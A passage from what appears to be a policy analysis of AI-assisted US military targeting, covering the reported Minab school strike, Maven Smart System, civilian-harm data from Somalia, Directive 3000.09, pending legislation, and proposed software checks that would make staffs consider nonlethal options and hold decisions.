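If the file misidentifies a target, the error carries into the steps that follow. When a school is listed as a naval building, the weaponeer chooses a weapon to suit a naval building. If the collateral damage estimate relies on the same outdated file, it will omit the children in the school.

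A second failure seems to have occurred at the point of approval. Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

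The reported warnings are consistent with the story of the analyst's lost note, because commanders could have received a warning that a file was old without seeing the note that the building was now a school. The claim about the warnings rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published findings that would confirm it.

Two other checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, in which intelligence specialists test the accuracy of the information behind a target. The Decoder describes it as optional under US doctrine and says it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the Iran targets. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. The other is a review by staff who specialize in civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut these staff by about 90 per cent, that Central Command's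 team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

#### Did software play a part?

Nobody has publicly established that AI put the school on the target list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had. Klare calls AI's role unclear, although he also says a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who went further and blamed people. US databases had listed the site as military for years, so it could have reached a target list without AI.

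Semafor also argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. That defence is weaker if CNN's sources are right, because the age of the information was a reason to doubt the target.

A more plausible charge is that people checked less because they relied on the software. Officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected MSS to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The phrase "Pentagon Blames AI" in Erfan's headline is stronger than the findings he describes.

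Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to MSS that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Adding it was not an admission of fault, but if both accounts are accurate, staff were relying on the software for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

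The best-supported link to software is that a note in one program could not reach another, so reviews over the following years started from a false entry. This problem has little to do with AI, and faster software using the same database would have delivered the false entry sooner.

#### Was there an alternative to the strike?

The alerts to re-verify did point to a non-strike option, which was to look again before attacking. A recent satellite image might have been enough. A commander could object that an opening attack depends on surprise and that any target left for later may be empty by then. This objection is serious for a ship or a missile launcher, but weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years.

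Comparing a bomb with nonlethal means would not have corrected the file, because the staff would have made the comparison for the wrong target. But it could have led them to jam the supposed naval facility's radios instead, which would probably have killed nobody. No published account describes how the staff chose the means for this target, so it is unknown whether anyone made that comparison.

The Pentagon's own findings are not public. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. CNN's sources also complained that leaders had not ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike and judge its effect on the wider mission. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. According to Crust News' *Hegseth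 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

### Who makes the final decision?

The military responds to concerns about AI targeting by saying that people make the decisions. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March, as quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*. He said the same about decisions on what not to shoot, and added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

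Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts him. CNN reported that senior commanders approved the strikes despite a warning. But a final human decision is a weak safeguard if the file is wrong or the officer has no time to question it. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output.

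Witnesses made the same point on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person approving a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She gave Ukraine as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes.

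Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI compresses the sequence from detection to attack, it becomes hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before the strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would instead ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether investigators can audit its decisions. He said that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, and that it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

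The testimony was mostly argument, with few cases. It also shows that Cooper's assurance is incomplete, because a commander can make every final decision and still see only one option for each target. The assurance does not cover who chose that option or what the staff left out.

### Early Maven use in Somalia

The longest comparison of civilian harm before and after AI comes from Somalia. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, published it with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces. He takes the date from the journalist Katrina Manson and compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by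 a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

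The rise in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four.

Shabibi concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that modest conclusion. They do not show that Maven caused the increase, and he does not say they do. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the later period mixes strikes that may have used it with strikes that did not.

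Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll.

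Maven may still have contributed to the number of strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. An analyst who compared only deaths per strike would miss that effect.

The quality of the early software is also unknown. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

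Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. His article contains no response from the Pentagon. US Africa Command counted far fewer civilian casualties than Airwars did. In 2020 it still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two, according to The Intercept (2020). Yet its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

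A similar comparison will be harder for current strikes. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but that in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### What the files record

An airstrike in Iraq shows that a military file may contain little information about the use of AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that machine learning had helped identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing metres from a parked car. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

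Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two answers a military spokesperson gave when journalists asked whether AI had played a part. The spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of it at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes the technology officer had described. The second answer undermines the first, because a file that never mentions AI can't show whether it was used. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target.

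The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. Public accounts do not make clear whether that label stays with the information once it enters a strike file.

Shabibi describes another case, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, who later said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim. The raid was under way 300 metres away, so the commander may have had very little time. The published account does not say how much, or whether anyone suggested watching the vehicle or warning the men away.

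| Case | Did the staff analyse nonlethal means? | Did anyone present alternatives? | Is there a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran campaign, 2026 | Strike totals cannot show this | Not established | Planning files are not public |
| Minab, 2026 | Not established | Alerts to re-verify, according to anonymous sources; no other alternative reported | An investigation report exists, still unreleased in mid-October |
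| Iraq, February 2024 | Not established | Not established | An internal investigation exists; the command could not say whether AI was involved |
| Barisha, 2019 | Not established | Not established | The military reviewed the case twice and never released the second result |
| Somalia, 2017–2019 | Casualty counts cannot show this | Casualty counts cannot show this | Public for at least one strike, near El Buur |

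The strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. It came a few months after Maven reached Somalia, though nobody has shown that Maven was involved. Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to correct this, as The Intercept (2019) reported. The Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept later published, found that those involved had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

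Opening the other files might not answer the first two questions, because doctrine does not require a staff to record the nonlethal options it rejects. A file could look the same whether the planner carefully considered jamming or never thought of it.

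## Which rules and software designs could keep the steps in place?

The main public US rules on military AI address whether a weapon works as intended and whether a person remains responsible for using it. They do not require a staff to analyse nonlethal means or to show a commander an alternative to a strike. A joint force commander (JFC) can order the staff to do both. The Pentagon buys the Maven Smart System (MSS), so it can also ask for screens that make the two steps harder to skip.

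### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), comes closest to a general rule for targeting software. It sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", including armed vehicles and aircraft with people on board. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only what an operator has selected, although it may find possible targets and point them out.

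The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not ban any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

MSS does some of what the directive describes, since it draws boxes around possible targets and shows them to an operator. But the directive covers such functions only in a weapon system. If MSS is a planning tool that passes an order to a gun, the gun is the weapon system that the directive governs. Software that only recommends can therefore fall outside the directive even when its recommendation determines what the gun fires at.

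Bringing MSS under the directive would not restore the missing steps. Reviewers could confirm that the software ranks aircraft correctly and that an operator can cancel an order, but never check whether the list includes a jammer.

The directive's text may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim of the memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops, allies and partners if a revision cut testing short or limited commanders' judgment. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear from the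 public record whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

### Is Maven Smart System a weapon system?

The journalist Katrina Manson put this question to General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, for a WIRED investigation. He answered, "Oh, absolutely," according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarized the article. Palantir officials disagree, saying that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a munition.

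Emelia Probasco, who has studied the Army's exercises with MSS, agrees with Donahue. She was once a Navy fire control officer with the authority to launch Tomahawk missiles. According to Hvylya, her reason is that anyone who uses MSS to decide on lethal force needs the kind of training that weapon operators get.

Palantir has a point about the jet, since a radio also carries coordinates to a pilot and isn't considered a weapon. But MSS also ranks the aircraft, which a radio doesn't do. The comparison also fits Army artillery badly, where MSS sends the fire order straight to the system that controls the guns.

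CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised directive should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead calls for tighter definitions within the existing framework, because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

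Classifying the software as a weapon system would matter most for testing and training. Hvylya reports that this status would bring stricter oversight. Stricter oversight might catch more false detections, but it would add a nonlethal option only if testers treated the lack of one as a fault.

### Civilian-harm policy

In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, released an action plan on civilian harm and called protecting civilians "a strategic priority and a moral imperative", according to ExecutiveGov. The department followed with an instruction in 2023. The Pentagon has since reportedly cut about 90 per cent of the staff who would carry out such a policy.

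Commanders still affirm the duty to protect civilians. In a memo dated 26 May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command told his forces that "protecting civilian life" was paramount and that commitment to the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

A duty to limit harm gives a staff a reason to consider jamming a radar near houses. But the staff can also meet that duty by using a smaller bomb or striking when fewer people are nearby, so the duty does not require a comparison of lethal and nonlethal means. It also works best when someone has the job of raising it, and few people now have that job.

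### What Congress has passed and proposed

The annual defence policy law for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and to develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses. The Pentagon could use that framework to test whether a model ever proposes jamming, but the requirement to assess models does not oblige it to show commanders alternatives.

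The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. According to Liang, the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would require that operators can supervise a system, step in and take manual control. The systems covered would also have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", which comes closer than anything else in these texts to filling the gap in strike files.

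Such a record would show why the software selected the radar near the houses. It might not show why no jammer appeared among the options, because rejecting a means is not part of selecting a target. Senators could fix this by adding a few words to the bill so that the record also covers the means considered. The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A missing jammer would probably not qualify, because the software would have worked as its designers intended.

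Much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's text also refers to "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit this to Senator Mark Kelly, while Liang traces most of the framework to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Another section, from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". If that study covered weaponeering, it could show whether officers are losing the ability to think of options the screen leaves out.

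The House bill's section titles, as listed by the House Armed Services Committee, include an AI incident reporting programme and an update of policy on "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". The quoted phrase could cover software that only makes recommendations, but Liang notes that the House leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits on military use of AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

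### What operators learn

A rule that staffs should consider jamming achieves little if the officers don't know what a jammer can do. The Joint Targeting School's ten-day staff course includes 25 hours of lectures. Information, space and cyberspace get one hour each, and another three hours cover air-to-surface weapons, the air component's assets and surface-to-surface fires.

The subjects get equal hours, but their learning objectives differ. Students must identify the current capabilities and limitations of aircraft and surface weapons, while for cyberspace they must explain "concepts, organizations, and applications". A graduate may therefore know roughly what a bomb will do to a radar, but know only which organization to contact about the radar's network. No lesson title mentions electronic warfare or AI, although the hour on air assets may include jamming aircraft.

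The course covers capabilities analysis in a one-hour lecture and a two-hour exercise, in which students build lists of asset-target interactions (ATIs) and brief their recommendations. The instructors provide no answers. The exercise would be a good place to practise comparing a jammer with a bomb, but the syllabus sets no minimum number of nonlethal entries.

Training on MSS is newer and shorter. The Army's planned operator course lasts eight hours. According to Hvylya, Maven users lack formal training, whereas operators of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how the system could fail. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that the Army also plans to teach MSS at its staff college and to senior planners.

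Stenson also mentions a course for "Low-Code/No-Code" builders. Staff who can build their own functions might be able to add a field for nonlethal means without waiting for Palantir.

### A nonlethal field that staffs must complete

The Pentagon can influence the software's design because it is paying for the software. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that making MSS a program of record would provide "stable funding" for its development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). But the Air Force's published experiments with planning software include no trial of the designs discussed below, and the evidence for these designs is indirect. The time figures are illustrative unless they come from a real campaign.

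The simplest design would keep a target file off the draft joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL) until a planner had added an entry stating the desired effect, a nonlethal means that might produce it, and the reason for accepting or rejecting that means. For the radar, the entry might be "no usable tracks for two hours; one jamming aircraft; feasible".

If each entry took two minutes, the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day would need 11.4 hours of staff time, or between one and two officers on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would need 33 hours. A large headquarters could handle this work, especially if staffs fill in most entries before the fighting starts.

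The field would have to be compulsory. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, so officers in a hurry would probably skip an optional field. But they could fill a compulsory one with "not applicable" or paste in the last target's answer. Somebody would have to read the entries, since most command posts followed the official planning procedure only when someone was checking.

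A language model could complete the field in a second. This might help if the model suggests a means the planner had not thought of, but if the planner accepts the text unread, the entry shows only that the model ran. Requiring the planner to name a specialist they consulted would make an empty answer harder to give. Because this would take much longer than two minutes, it makes more sense for a radar near houses than for one in open desert.

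### A hold button beside the ranked assets

When an operator compares aircraft by time to strike, the screen could also show a row for "keep observing". The row would give the time of the next satellite pass or drone flight, what it might reveal and how long the target is likely to stay put. A pairing formula can already include a null assignment, and this row would show that choice to the operator. The closest feature in MSS is the re-review function that Palantir added after Minab.

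Suppose a staff has files on 1,000 fixed buildings and 20 of the files are wrong. A fresh image reveals the mistake in three cases out of four, and an analyst needs ten minutes to study each image. Checking every building would take 167 hours and find 15 errors, or about 11 hours per error. That is a reasonable amount of work to avoid bombing a school, but the same checks would not be worth the time for mobile launchers, many of which would have driven away.

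A list sorted by time to strike would put "keep observing" at the bottom, where few people would see it, so that option needs a fixed place in the list. Officers may also hold to avoid blame, and an officer who keeps holding may let a real threat survive. Each hold should therefore expire at a set time and force a new decision.

### A log of rejected matches

Staffs already have to assess the feasibility of every ATI, and a log would preserve the ones they drop. The software could automatically record which kinds of capability it searched, which matches it removed, and why (no authority, no data, or an aircraft too far away). An operator would add a reason only for matches removed by hand, which would take perhaps ten seconds each.

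A log would have helped after the February 2024 strike in Iraq, when a military spokesperson could not say whether AI had played a part. An investigator could use it to check whether a staff had considered jamming and rejected it, or had never listed it as an option.

The log could be useful long before an investigation. If 60 cyber options in a month fail because they lack approval, the JFC knows which permission to seek earlier. If most jamming options fail because the database has no figures, the remedy is better data. Staffs are more likely to keep an honest log if it helps them get something they need.

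If the menu of reasons includes "other", many officers will choose it. Officers may also write to protect themselves if they expect lawyers to read the log. Secrecy is harder to solve, because even the existence of a cyber option may be too sensitive for most MSS users to see. In that case, the log could show those users a neutral code and keep the details on a more restricted network.

### A check for different courses of action

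For whole missions, software could compare draft courses of action (COAs) on the six points of difference listed in JP 5-0, such as the main effort and the primary mechanism. If every draft for supplying the cut-off garrison depended on destroying the radar, the program would warn the staff and request one that did not. Telling a model to plan "without attacking the radar" is more likely to produce a new idea than asking it for ten more plans.

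Drafting the extra COA would take seconds or minutes, but wargaming it would still take hours, and a busy staff would resist doing so. The staff could save some of that time by first testing the new COA for adequacy and feasibility, then wargaming it only if it passes.

The check would not prevent "throwaway" COAs and might encourage them, since even a weak plan to use the road counts as different. A program can also pass by relabeling the same bombing plan, for example as "suppression". An officer who didn't write the plans would have to read them. Any requirement for an alternative runs these risks, but the trial at Fort Leavenworth, where staff insisted on holding PreMortems because they found them useful, gives some reason for hope.

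### Audits of what appears and what commanders choose

An audit could count how often a non-strike option, such as jamming, appeared on the screen, how often it was feasible and how often the commander chose it. If jamming never appears, the fault is probably in the software or its data. If it appears often but is rarely feasible, the force may lack jammers or permission to use them. If it is feasible but never chosen, it may have been included only as a token option, or strikes may have been better.

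If each file takes half an hour to read, an auditor can read 100 randomly chosen files in 50 hours and estimate the share with a non-strike option to within about ten percentage points. A long run of identical choices is also informative, because if each decision had a one-in-ten chance of going to an alternative, 50 decisions in a row without one would happen only about once in 200 times.

Auditors could also plant test cases. They would give crews an invented radar beside a housing block, with good data on jamming it, and check whether the jamming option reached the commander. The Air Force sprint of July 2026 already changed the rules of engagement partway through a scenario, so such a case would fit into existing experiments. It is the most direct test of the designs above, because the auditors know in advance which option should appear.

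A quota would make the audit unreliable. If headquarters required 20 per cent of actions to be nonlethal, staffs could meet the figure by jamming radars that nobody had planned to attack. The audit needs auditors who don't answer to the commander under review, but the Pentagon has been cutting or proposing to cut the offices that might supply them.

### When a check could cost lives

The most serious objection to all of these designs is that people can die during the delay they add. Suppose a launcher has a 5 per cent chance of firing in any given minute, and its missile would kill three people on average. A two-minute check adds a chance of almost 10 per cent that the launcher fires before it is struck, which amounts to about 0.3 expected deaths. If a mistaken strike would kill six people, the check saves lives on balance only if it prevents such a mistake at least once in every 20 uses.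 A staff already sure of its target would do better to strike without the check.

For a radar on next week's list, the same two minutes cost nobody's life. The checks can therefore vary with the time available and the risk to civilians:

| Situation | Before acting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher about to fire | One click to record an imminent threat | Review within a day |
| Launcher exposed for 12 minutes | See the hold row and any nonlethal means already in range | Automatic log; sample audit |
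| Radar in open desert, planned for next week | Short nonlethal entry | Sample audit |
| Radar near houses, planned for next week | Fresh image, specialist's advice and a comparison of means | Audit of every case |

A jamming aircraft already on station, with permission to act, would also make the nonlethal option nearly as quick as the missile.

The first row is the weak point, because an officer in a hurry has a reason to label every target an imminent threat. The software should record who applied that label and what was known at the time. If a command applies it to 80 per cent of its fixed-building targets, the auditors should start with those files.
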